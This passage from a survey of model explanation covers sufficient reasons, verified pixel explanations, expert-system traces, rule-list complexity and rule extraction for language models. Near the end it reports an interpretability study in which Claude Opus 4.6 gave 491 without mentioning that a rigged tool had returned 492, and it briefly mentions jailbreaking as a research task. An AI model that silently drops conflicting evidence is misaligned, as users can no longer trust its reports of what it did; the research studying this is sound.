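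Some models make short reasons easier to find by design. A neural additive model scores each feature with a separate small network and adds the scores. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), if no features interact, an algorithm can find the shortest reason with a number of checks proportional to the number of features. For general networks, the typical approach is still to delete features one at a time and verify the result.

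### Reasons that hold with high probability

One could accept a few exceptions in return for a shorter reason. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied sets *S* for which

P(*M*(*y*) = *M*(*x*) | *y* agrees with *x* on *S*) ≥ δ,

where *y* is a random input and every combination of the other features is equally likely. This corresponds to the precision that Anchors estimates.

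For the 21-input majority function with every input on, fixing seven inputs instead of 11 makes the model output "yes" 97% of the time. But any seven inputs work equally well, so there are still 116,280 equally good explanations.

Finding such sets is even harder in theory. Deciding whether one exists with at most *k* features is NP^PP-complete for any δ in [0.5, 1). The NP part comes from searching through the possible sets, and the PP part comes from deciding, for each set, whether the share of inputs with the same output reaches an exact threshold.

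Sampling makes the second part easier if one only needs to distinguish a probability of at least δ from one that is clearly lower, but the search remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of the smallest size, where *d* is the number of features and α is any positive number. With α = ½, for example, the factor is √*d*, which is 100 for an input with 10,000 features. Such an algorithm may still often find a short explanation.

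### Skipping the solver where possible

Researchers have made proven reasons much faster to compute by using approximations that never wrongly free a feature. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) first compute the range of values each unit in the network can take. In one example, the inputs are 0.7 and 0.2 and the output scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class. If the second input can vary from 0.2 to 0.5, the first score stays between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges do not overlap, so the algorithm can free the second input without calling the solver.

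If the first input varies from 0 to 0.7 instead, the calculated ranges are 0.2 to 1.0 and −0.3 to 0.5. These overlap, so the solver has to decide. The ranges still simplify its task, because a ReLU unit that is certain to stay on, or certain to stay off, no longer needs a separate yes/no variable in the constraints.

The largest improvement was for a network with six layers of 12 units that recognised digits from 64 features, where the average time per explanation fell from 19.5 seconds to 2.1 seconds. For a network with six layers of eight units and 784 input pixels, it fell from about seven and a half minutes to two minutes. The method was slower than the original on several simpler networks. Gomes and colleagues describe the additional steps as a minimal overhead, but on the 784-pixel network the solver accounted for only 0.13 of the remaining 2,513 seconds. The networks were very small,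 with at most 16 units per layer.

### Proving reasons on a simplified network

Bassan and colleagues simplify the network by merging units that behave similarly, and they calculate output ranges that are certain to contain the original network's scores. A set of features that guarantees the smaller network's output also guarantees the original network's output.

A set of features can be sufficient for the original network without being provably sufficient on a smaller, merged version of it. In a toy example, fixing one input is enough to guarantee the original network's answer. When three hidden units are merged into one, the ranges for the two classes are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, and because they overlap, the guarantee can't be proved on the smaller network. The algorithm then separates one of the three units again. The ranges narrow to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, so the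 one input is proven sufficient. If checking the smaller network produces a possible counterexample, the algorithm tests it on the original network before deciding whether to keep the feature.

This reduced the average time from 208 seconds to 122 for a digit, and from six and a half hours to just under three for a traffic sign. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard deletion algorithm.

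These guarantees are narrower than the one for Rosa. Gomes and colleagues let a free feature take any value in its range, but Bassan and colleagues let free pixels vary only within a small distance of their original values. A sufficient reason of this second kind mainly explains why small disturbances do not change the output, and does not cover a very different image that shares the fixed pixels.

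### FAME and what abstraction gives up

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, uses the same narrower guarantee and frees many pixels at once. This is risky if the program only checks each pixel separately. In the five-input majority example, the algorithm could free either A or B, but not both.

FAME avoids this mistake by adding up the effects. It uses abstract interpretation, which replaces exact calculations with bounds that are certain to contain the true values. For each rival class *i*, it calculates the lead that the predicted class is certain to have, *b*ᵢ, and the most by which changing pixel *j* could reduce that lead, *c*ᵢⱼ. It can free a set of pixels *A* if

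Σ *c*ᵢⱼ ≤ *b*ᵢ for every rival class *i*,

where the sum covers all the pixels in *A*. After freeing one group, FAME recalculates the bounds for a smaller set of possible changes, which often lets it free more pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, the leading earlier method, which uses an exact solver. They tested fully connected networks with two hidden layers of ten units each, and convolutional networks with roughly 800 to 1,100 hidden units in total.

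| Network | VERIX+: features in the explanation | VERIX+: seconds | FAME: features in the explanation | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster every time, and its explanations were shorter for three of the four networks.

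Because of the abstraction, FAME cannot guarantee that no feature in its explanation is superfluous. Any pixel it frees is unnecessary given the ones that remain fixed, but it may keep an unnecessary pixel because the bounds are too loose to prove that the pixel can be freed. Its explanations therefore meet the first condition for a sufficient reason but may fail the second. This made little difference on the small networks. An exact solver shortened the average explanation from 122 pixels to 114 for the convolutional digit network, and could not shorten it at all for the convolutional traffic sign network.

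Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to a ResNet, an image network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. The network had five convolutional layers and classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 1,024-pixel images. A single round of FAME freed fewer than six pixels on average, but repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes, leaving an explanation of 548 pixels. For the complete procedure, they report an average of only 241 freed pixels, which leaves 783. They do not explain why the average is lower with the additional steps, which should only free more pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network, so it is not known how many of the remaining pixels are superfluous.

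### Whether hundreds of pixels explain anything

A reason with 548 pixels is a rule with 548 conditions that explains just one image. Judging by the experiments on how many rules people can use, this is no more readable than a long rule list. A proven reason can be useful for a loan or a medical test with a dozen meaningful features, but a single pixel means little to a person.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a digit-recognition network with roughly 230,000 ReLU units. They considered the standard explanation too large to be meaningful because it covered so much of the image. It was so large partly because the usual algorithm keeps a pixel whenever the solver runs out of time, even though the pixel may not matter.

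The FAVEX method separates these cases by sorting pixels into those it can safely free, those for which it found a change that alters the output, and those it could not resolve. In the paper's example, the second group covered a small area and showed how the digit could turn into another one. This picture is much easier to understand, but those pixels guarantee the output only together with the unresolved ones.

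### Reasons over prototypes

Another proposal is to use larger units of meaning. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are parts of training images stored as typical of a class. The usual explanation for such a network's output is the set of prototypes that match best.

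One example is a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. A picture scores 8 against the prototype of a royal penguin's beak, 3 against the prototype of an emperor's yellow neck patch, and at most 2 against each of the other three prototypes. The network's totals are 115 for royal and 47 for emperor, and its explanation is the royal beak.

But the beak alone does not guarantee this answer. Another picture could also score 8 for the royal beak, but 7 for the neck patch and 6 for an emperor's beak. The totals would then be 115 for royal and 137 for emperor, even though the royal beak would still be the best match. Adding the neck patch to the explanation guarantees the answer. If the royal beak scores 8, the neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores above 3, the least favourable combination still gives 95 for royal and 81 for emperor.

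Finding such reasons does not require a solver, because the final step is a weighted sum whose worst case is easy to calculate. Soria and colleagues added prototypes in order of their scores until the output was certain. The average number they needed was:

| Images | All outputs | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
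| Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

The usual explanation, which shows a fixed number of the best matches, is often misleading because the ten best matches were rarely enough to guarantee the output, except for handwritten digits. Soria and colleagues concluded that the guaranteed explanations were arguably too large for people to interpret, which they saw as a finding about the networks rather than a fault of their method. Wrong outputs needed the most prototypes, so the guaranteed explanations were hardest to read when people are most likely to want them. Martens and Provost, by contrast, had found that explanations of wrongly flagged web pages were shorter than average.

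Prototypes also have no names, so a reader still has to work out what each one represents. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) instead gives reasons in terms of concepts that people can describe in words.

### Inputs that have no sufficient reason

For a table with fixed columns or an image of fixed size, there is always at least one sufficient reason, because fixing the entire input fixes the output. For a text or molecule, there may be none if the explanation is a part of the input and has to hold for every larger input that contains it. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, give the example of a model that correctly classifies "great" as positive and "not great" as negative. No part of the text "great" can guarantee a positive answer, since "not great" contains it too.

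One study proved that an explanation method can give a sufficient reason for every output if and only if no input is part of another input with a different output. Nine of the ten collections of texts, molecules and proteins in the study did not meet this condition. In one collection of molecules, 14% of the molecules were part of another molecule with a different label. A model that reproduces the labels in such a collection cannot have a sufficient reason for every output, however much computation is available.

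## Explaining one output from a rule set that already exists

A program can search a rule set and show only the rules that produced a given output. Expert systems, which gave advice using rules that specialists had helped to write by hand, already did this in the 1970s. This weakens the argument for not building the rule set, which relies on the assumption that someone who asks about one output would have to read every rule.

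### MYCIN's traces

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on infections. The original version had 200 rules, according to *Details of the Consultation System*, and a later one had 450. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how doctors could question its advice. During each consultation, MYCIN recorded its goals, such as identifying an organism, and the rules it tried for each goal. If a rule failed, MYCIN also recorded which condition made it fail.

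Doctors explored this record with two commands, WHY and HOW. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed the one rule for which it needed the answer. That rule would help to establish the organism's family. A second WHY brought up the rule that used the family to identify the organism. HOW showed where a fact had come from. For one laboratory result, MYCIN replied that the doctor had entered it in answer to question 11.

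Doctors could also ask about MYCIN's conclusions. When one asked how MYCIN had identified an organism as *E. coli*, the answer listed three rules and the doctor's own earlier suggestion, and it could be understood without reading the other rules. The suggestion had a certainty of 0.3, and the three rules raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74.

MYCIN answered some questions at greater length. When a doctor asked how it had used the organism's need for oxygen, it listed 17 rules: three that had used this information, five that had failed because of it, and nine that had failed for other reasons. To explain why it had not reached a conclusion, MYCIN had to find every rule that could have produced that conclusion and report why each had failed. This was easy for streptococcus because only one rule could have identified it.

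### What the traces left out

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The traces were poor teaching material. For example, one rule said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but MYCIN did not contain the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and permanently discolours teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can decide to break the rule when the infection is more dangerous than the drug.

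The traces also did not show the strategy behind the rules. One rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17. This condition avoided a pointless question about children, but it looked just like the medical evidence in the same rule. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them, so it could not give a medical reason for the order of its questions. Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to work out what the parts were for.

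Missing reasons matter less when the aim is to explain a learned model. A network trained on past prescriptions might rule out tetracycline for children without representing anything about teeth. A trace that leaves out teeth could then fully explain how the network reached its output, although it would not show a doctor whether the output was medically right.

### XCON's upkeep

A large rule set can be hard to maintain even if users only need short traces. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program, also known as XCON, that checked orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out how to assemble the parts. By 1986, it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to the lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

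*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital developed a new rule language for its successor.

A trace of one order does not show how changing a rule will affect all future orders, which anyone who changes the rule needs to know. Extracted rules avoid some of the work of updating rules, since a program can extract them again whenever the model changes. But if people checked the old rules by hand, they would have to check the new ones too.

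### Traces in trees, lists and votes

The length of a trace depends on how the rules work together. In a decision tree, each input follows one path. For example, a tree for "at least 11 of 21" can test the inputs in order and stop as soon as 11 are on or 11 are off. This tree has 705,432 branches, but no path has more than 21 tests. Some of the tests on a path may be unnecessary. If a tree for the loan model tests Rosa's job and payment record first, her path has four tests, even though renting and having another loan are enough for refusal.

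In an ordered list, a rule applies only if every earlier rule has failed. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, give this example with three yes/no features:

- If *x* and *y* are on, answer "no".
- Otherwise, if *x* and *z* are off, answer "yes".
- Otherwise, if *y* is off and *z* is on, answer "no".
- Otherwise, answer "yes".

If only *z* is on, the third rule gives the answer. That rule is a complete explanation because its conditions exclude the first two rules. The first needs *y* on, and the second needs *z* off.

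That is not always so. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a list that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000:

- If the person is married, predict "yes".
- Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict "no".
- Otherwise, predict "yes".

For a separated man who lives outside a family, the second rule gives the answer "no". Being male and not a husband does not guarantee this answer, because the first rule would apply if his marital status were "married", so a sufficient reason must also include his marital status. An answer from the 500th rule in a list could need extra facts to exclude the 499 rules before it, although one fact often excludes many rules at once.

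Rosa's refusal has the same difficulty. It comes from the "otherwise" line of the loan rules, which has no conditions, so a full trace has to show why all four approval rules failed. Two facts are enough to show this, because three of the rules require a home and the fourth requires the applicant to have no other loan.

When rules vote, as in ECLAIRE's rule sets, a trace needs the rules that fired on both sides. The following five rules reproduce the loan model exactly if a tie means refusal:

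- If the applicant has a steady job, vote to approve.
- If the applicant has missed no payment, vote to approve.
- If the applicant rents, vote to refuse.
- If the applicant has another loan, vote to refuse.
- If the applicant rents and has another loan, vote to refuse.

All five rules fire for Rosa, and the vote is three to two for refusal. If the bank showed her only "if the applicant rents, vote to refuse", she might think that renting was enough for refusal. But without the other loan, the vote would have been two to one for approval. A random forest's trace is much longer, because it includes a path from every tree.

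Chains of rules also lengthen traces. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) gives an example in which one rule divides an applicant's monthly debt of $2,000 by an income of $5,000, and a second refuses the loan because the result, 0.4, is too high. The full trace shows both rules. A shorter version shows only the last step, and the simplest gives the ratio of 0.4 as the reason the applicant is not eligible. The simplest version leaves out the limit, about 0.35, and how to calculate the ratio, so the applicant can't tell how much debt to pay off.

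### How hard it is to shorten a trace

A program can produce a trace quickly, but finding a sufficient reason may take much longer. Ordyniak and colleagues compared different kinds of models with yes/no features:

| Task for one output | Decision tree or ordered diagram | Rule set or ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | coNP-hard |
| Find the shortest sufficient reason | NP-hard | coNP-hard |
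| Find the smallest change that alters the output | Polynomial time | NP-hard |

Explaining one output of a rule set or rule list is coNP-hard, even if no rule has more than a fixed number of conditions. This means it is at least as hard as checking an extracted rule against a neural network.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, have an example that helps to show why. Four rules identify common hollyhocks:

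- The plant is deciduous, has heart-shaped leaves and does not have large flowers.
- The plant is deciduous and has heart-shaped leaves, large flowers and a light green stem.
- The plant is deciduous, has heart-shaped leaves and does not have a light green stem.
- The plant is deciduous, does not have heart-shaped leaves, and has large flowers and a light green stem.

Suppose a deciduous plant has heart-shaped leaves, small flowers and a light green stem. Only the first rule fires, and it mentions flower size. But flower size makes no difference here, because if the flowers were large, the second rule would fire instead and give the same output. The sufficient reason is that the plant is deciduous and has heart-shaped leaves, which is shorter than any of the four rules. To find it, a program has to check that the rules together cover every plant with those two features. No known method always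 does this quickly when there are many rules and features.

The form of the rules matters too. Audemard and colleagues also wrote the same definition as an ordered list whose first rule is "if the plant is deciduous and has heart-shaped leaves, yes".

"On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers" compares seven kinds of models on nine types of question, including finding a sufficient reason and counting the inputs that get a particular answer. All nine can be answered in polynomial time for decision trees. None can for DNF rule sets, ordered lists, random forests, boosted trees or two kinds of neural network, unless P = NP. Converting a network into a list of rules therefore doesn't guarantee that its outputs become easier to explain. Converting it into a decision tree makes these questions answerable in time polynomial in the tree's size, but the tree may be enormous.

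These are worst cases, and small rule sets are much easier to explain. Ordyniak and colleagues proved that for a set or list of *k* rules, the time to find even the shortest reason is at most *f*(*k*) × *n*^*c*, where *n* is the size of the problem, *c* is a constant and *f* depends only on *k*. A model with few rules can therefore have many features and still be explained in a manageable time. However, *f* can grow extremely fast, so the result doesn't show that this is true for models with thousands of rules.

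In Yu and colleagues' experiments, finding a sufficient reason took 2 milliseconds on average for ordered lists and 196 milliseconds for small neural networks with simplified weights. They had trained the lists directly on data rather than extracting them from the networks, so the lists did not have to reproduce the networks' behaviour. Still, the result shows that ordinary lists can be easy to explain even though the worst case is hard in theory.

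### Building a rule set from single-output explanations

One can also build a rule set by explaining many outputs and collecting the reasons. A program that finds every sufficient reason for every possible loan applicant ends up with the four approval rules and six refusal rules, one for each pair of unfavourable facts. For a larger model, the collection will usually be incomplete. With the 21-input majority function, 1,000 different reasons for "yes" would cover only 1,000 of the 352,716 cases in which exactly 11 inputs are on.

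Proven reasons can't contradict each other, because the model gives only one output for each input. Rules from methods such as Anchors and LORE can have exceptions, so two rules may give opposite answers for the same person. Anyone who merges these rules then has to order them or take a vote among them, which makes the traces longer.

In *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire*, Tang and Surdeanu (2022) built a rule set this way for identifying the relationship between two people or things mentioned in a sentence. One part of their system marks the important words, and another predicts the relationship using only those words. In "John's daughter, Emma, likes swimming", the system marks "daughter" and predicts that Emma is John's child. A program then combines the marked word, the types of the two names and the grammatical links between them into a rule that can apply to other sentences.

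The resulting rules performed considerably better than rules written by experts but not as well as the neural model, so part of the model's behaviour was lost in the conversion. Tang and Surdeanu argued that this loss may be acceptable because an expert can correct one rule without affecting other parts of the model, whereas changing a neural network to fix one mistake can alter many other outputs. XCON's history suggests that this advantage may shrink as the number of rules grows.

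### Using rules to shorten explanations

Yu and colleagues combined the two approaches by using rules to shorten explanations of single outputs. The rules describe how features are related in the training data, such as "if someone is a husband, that person is married", not how the model behaves. Their program finds these rules by treating each feature in turn as the target, and keeps only those with no exceptions in the training data.

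These rules let the solver ignore impossible inputs. Suppose the data show that every man living outside a family is separated. The separated man's sex and relationship category are then enough to explain his income prediction, because together they imply that he isn't married.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 62 versions of 24 data sets, with an average of 1,964 rules for each version. On one set of income data, the average length of the shortest reasons for a neural network's outputs fell from 7.5 features to 3.0. For boosted trees on lending data, it fell only from 2.0 to 1.8. Users don't have to read all the background rules, because the program removes those that each explanation doesn't need and shows the rest. Users can then judge whether the remaining rules are believable.

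The same rules made counterfactual explanations longer. Without them, changing the man's status to "married" is enough to change the prediction, but with them his relationship category has to change too, because a married man living outside a family would contradict the data. For the neural network on the income data, the smallest change needed rose from an average of 1.4 features to 2.2. The longer explanations are more realistic if the background rules are true.

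Background rules also affect how many of Anchors' rules have exceptions. Only 7% of its rules for the neural networks had no exceptions when every combination of features counted as possible. This rose to 70% when Yu and colleagues excluded combinations that contradicted the background rules, because many of the apparent exceptions described people who probably don't exist.

However, a rule without exceptions in the training data can still be false. On average, the background rules were more than 99% accurate on new data, but a reason that relies on a false rule loses its guarantee. Shortening a reason can also hide what the model uses. The income list tests marital status first, but the shortened reason for the separated man doesn't mention it, which could mislead a supervisor checking for discrimination.

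### Questions about the whole model

Several of Audemard and colleagues' nine questions concern the whole model. For example, a bank may want to know whether a feature is irrelevant, whether everyone who gets approved must have a particular feature, or whether a higher income can never turn an approval into a refusal. As with the supervisor's question about missed payments, explanations of single outputs can reveal a counterexample but cannot rule one out, unless their reasons together cover every possible applicant and so already form a complete rule set.

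The loan model's four approval rules contain only favourable conditions, so a reader can quickly see that gaining a home or paying off a loan can never turn an approval into a refusal.

A program can search a longer rule set. To check whether a decision tree ever approves people with missed payments, the program deletes the branches for people without missed payments and looks for a remaining branch that ends in "approve". With an unordered set of approval rules, it only has to find one rule that a person with a missed payment could satisfy. Proving that the rules approve everyone with a certain feature is much harder, because many rules may each cover some of those people.

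## Rules and single-output explanations for language models

Rule extraction is hard to apply to language models because text has no fixed columns such as "owns a home". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible passages of 64 tokens. Researchers have therefore looked for rules about the model's internal activity or tried to explain single outputs directly.

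Today's language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, called activations, and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives that token and every earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes information from these tokens in proportion to their weights. MLP layers process each token separately.

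A learned feature is a pattern of activations that tends to appear in similar texts, such as those about cars. Researchers often find these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary. They then read the texts in which a feature is most active and try to work out what it represents.

### Rules for attention heads

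Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, criticised this last step as subjective and often incomplete. They looked for explicit rules that predict when a learned feature in the output of one of GPT-2 small's attention heads becomes active. There are three kinds:

- **Skip-gram rules:** one token followed later by another activates the feature. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
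- **Absence rules:** a pair of tokens suppresses the feature. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes "English" less likely, which creates an exception to the first rule.
- **Counting rules:** the result depends on how often a pattern occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than another.

The method calculates two scores from the head's weights. Let *q* be a learned feature of the current token (the query), *k* a learned feature of an earlier token (the key) and *u* the output feature to be explained:

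attention score(*q*, *k*) = *d*_qᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *d*_k

value score(*k*) = *d*_kᵀ *W*_Vᵀ *u*

Here *d*_q and *d*_k are the activation patterns for *q* and *k*, and the three *W*s are the head's weight matrices. A high attention score means the head gives a large weight to an earlier token with *k* when the current token has *q*. A high value score means *k* then raises the output feature. Both scores must be positive for a skip-gram rule, whereas an absence rule has a high attention score but a negative value score.

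The input dictionary contains 24,576 learned features, which makes about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They ranked the remaining 10,000 pairs first by the product of the two scores, and then separately by using sample texts to estimate how much the output feature would change if a pair counted slightly more or less. The second ranking needed fewer rules to recognise the texts that activated a feature, but it produced more false positives.

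They tested the rules on 100 output features from each head. Half of the test texts were the ones that activated the feature most strongly, and in the other half the feature was inactive. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, and some features needed far fewer. For example, a single rule explained most of the behaviour of a first-layer feature that became active at the word "then" after an earlier "If". A feature for texts about cars needed a longer list, with pairs such as "vehicle" and "cruise" or "truck" and "seat".

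The rules fitted worse in later layers, even with more pairs. The test was also lenient, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledged. Randomly chosen inactive texts rarely resemble the active ones, so the test could miss many cases where a rule wrongly predicts activity.

Absence rules show why reading only the texts that activate a feature most can mislead. One feature activates at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears, the head shifts weight to that word and the feature becomes less active. Someone who read only the texts with the highest activation would see many web addresses and could easily overlook this exception.

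Such exceptions are common. Friedman and colleagues found a suppressing key for most of the features they examined, and such keys were more common in later layers. The paper gives the share for the first layer as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the suppressing key. To test these keys, the researchers added suppressing words to the start of texts, and the features' activity fell further with each copy. They found only a few counting rules, including one for a feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

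### The total for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues gave each one a dictionary of 2,048 output features. With 100 rules per feature, the total would be:

144 × 2,048 × 100 = 29,491,200 rules

In Lage and colleagues' experiment, each extra line slowed readers by one second. At that rate, reading all the rules without a break would take 341 days. The list would also have more rules than the attention layers have weights, which number about 28.3 million (12 layers with four 768 × 768 matrices each).

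This estimate is rough. Some features need only a few rules, and others may never become active, but the estimate leaves out absence rules, counting rules and the MLP layers. In later layers, the conditions are learned features rather than words, so each condition would also need to be explained.

As with MYCIN, a program could show just the rules that applied to a given text. However, these rules do not yet form a complete chain from the text to the next word. They predict when an output feature becomes active, but Friedman and colleagues had no formal description of what that feature then does.

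The learned features may also be an unreliable basis for rules. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also activate on any vaguely religious text, or even on text with no logical connection to religion. Readers would be unsure what a rule about such a feature meant, even if the rule was precise.

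### Short programs from small transformers

A long exact translation can sometimes be made much shorter. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) converted small transformers into programs in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. One operation selects earlier tokens and another combines information from them, as an attention head does. A third processes each token separately, as an MLP layer does.

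The method first defines a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. This translation is exact if a simple linear formula can replace the steps that rescale the activations between layers. But the number of lines grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method then removes every part it can without changing the model's outputs much, and replaces tables of numbers with simple named operations where possible.

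One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. The exact translation of a one-layer model for this task had 56 lines, and that of a four-layer model had 16,201,616. Both shrank to three lines, which calculate how often each character occurs and use these frequencies directly as the scores for the answer.

Another program copies a list in which no item occurs twice. It first records the item before each position. To continue after copying "7", it finds the position in the original list recorded as following "7" and outputs the item there. A third program checks brackets that can be nested up to four deep. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket if at least one is unclosed, and the end of the text only if none are.

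Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and then tested whether they also worked on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. An extraction counted as successful if the program matched the model on at least 90% of inputs. This test was strict because a single different token in an output counted as a mismatch.

| Type of task | Tasks with models that handled longer inputs | Successful extractions | Tasks without such models | Successful extractions |
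|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method failed for all the models that could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues attributed this to the models, which probably rely on tangled shortcuts instead of a short algorithm. The method worked for some of these models when the programs only had to match them on inputs of the training length, but those programs could not explain why the models failed on longer inputs.

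A short program can also contain long tables. In the sorting program, for example, one line uses a table with an entry for every pair of numbers, and another uses a function that the researchers had to interpret from sample inputs.

These results weaken premise 1 for models that have learned a single simple task. Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that a whole language model could be converted into a simple program, because its training text covers so much, including grammar and world knowledge. But a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks. The copying program uses the same mechanism as induction heads, which researchers have found in real language models.

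### Rules for individual activations

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, looked for rules about particular tasks in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their method, MechaRule, has four steps:

1. A language model compares successes and failures and proposes conditions, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". A rule-learning algorithm uses these conditions to predict when the studied model will succeed.
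2. The program selects a smaller set of test questions and a shortlist of activations that may affect the answers. In one experiment the shortlist had 43,008 activations.
3. It switches off whole groups of activations by replacing them with their average values. If a group has little effect, the program discards it. Otherwise, it splits the group in two and tests each half, until it reaches single activations.
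4. For each important activation, the program learns a rule that predicts which answers will change when that activation is off.

An activation counted as important if switching it off could change at least about 20% of the answers in one of the groups of test questions. A rule counted as reliable if its predictions on new examples had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the actual changes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The arithmetic questions used whole numbers below 300:

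| Model | Accuracy | Important activations found | Activations with reliable rules | Wrong answers that switching off one activation could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 48.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 11.7% |

In all three models, every correct answer depended on at least one of these activations, because switching it off made the answer wrong. For GPT-J, this covers only the 2% of questions it answered correctly. The last column doesn't provide a general way to fix errors, because different errors may need different activations switched off, and the same change could make other answers wrong.

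The second task was jailbreaking, in which a prompt gets a model to give a harmful answer instead of refusing. Across both tasks and all three models, MechaRule found 1,749 activations that affected the answers, and reliable rules for 399 of them, or 23%.

MechaRule's search needed 2.14% as many tests as a program that tested every shortlisted activation separately. It found 129 of the 133 activations with the strongest effects, but only 791 of all 1,198 important ones. It can miss an activation whose effect disappears when other activations in its group are also off.

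The rules from the first step helped less than one might expect. When Sovrano and colleagues grouped the test questions by how similar the model's activations were, without using any rules, they still found 342 activations with reliable rules. When they scrambled the rules, they found 124.

A MechaRule rule might be that switching off a certain activation makes the model's answer wrong if the first number is divisible by 3. A researcher can learn from this rule when the activation matters, but not how the model adds two numbers. Sovrano and colleagues also cautioned that their tests show an activation is necessary for an answer, not that it is sufficient.

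### A knowledge base of a model's facts

GPTKB is an attempt to write out a language model's factual knowledge as a knowledge base. A program asks the model for facts about one subject, stores the answers, and then asks about the people, places and things they mention. The method is pedagogical because it uses only the model's answers.

Such a knowledge base can help people find false or contradictory statements, and a program can search it quickly. But an entry such as "Montreal is in Canada" mostly repeats an answer the model has already given. It doesn't show whether the model uses that fact when it answers a different question about Montreal. The model might instead rely on which words often appear together. A list of facts also leaves out how the model writes a poem, adds numbers or decides to refuse a request. To explain an output, the knowledge base would need rules that describe how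 the model uses the facts, and evidence that the model follows those rules.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains one output by showing which learned features were active and estimating how much each one affected the others and the output. Anthropic published this method for language models in 2025. The graph resembles a MYCIN trace, except that its steps are estimated effects between learned features instead of rules that people wrote.

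*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses an attribution graph to investigate a misleading answer from Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a programming tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

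The graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, before it used the tool. This early answer influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The graph explains the output much better than a list of important words would, because it shows an intermediate result that isn't in the user's question.

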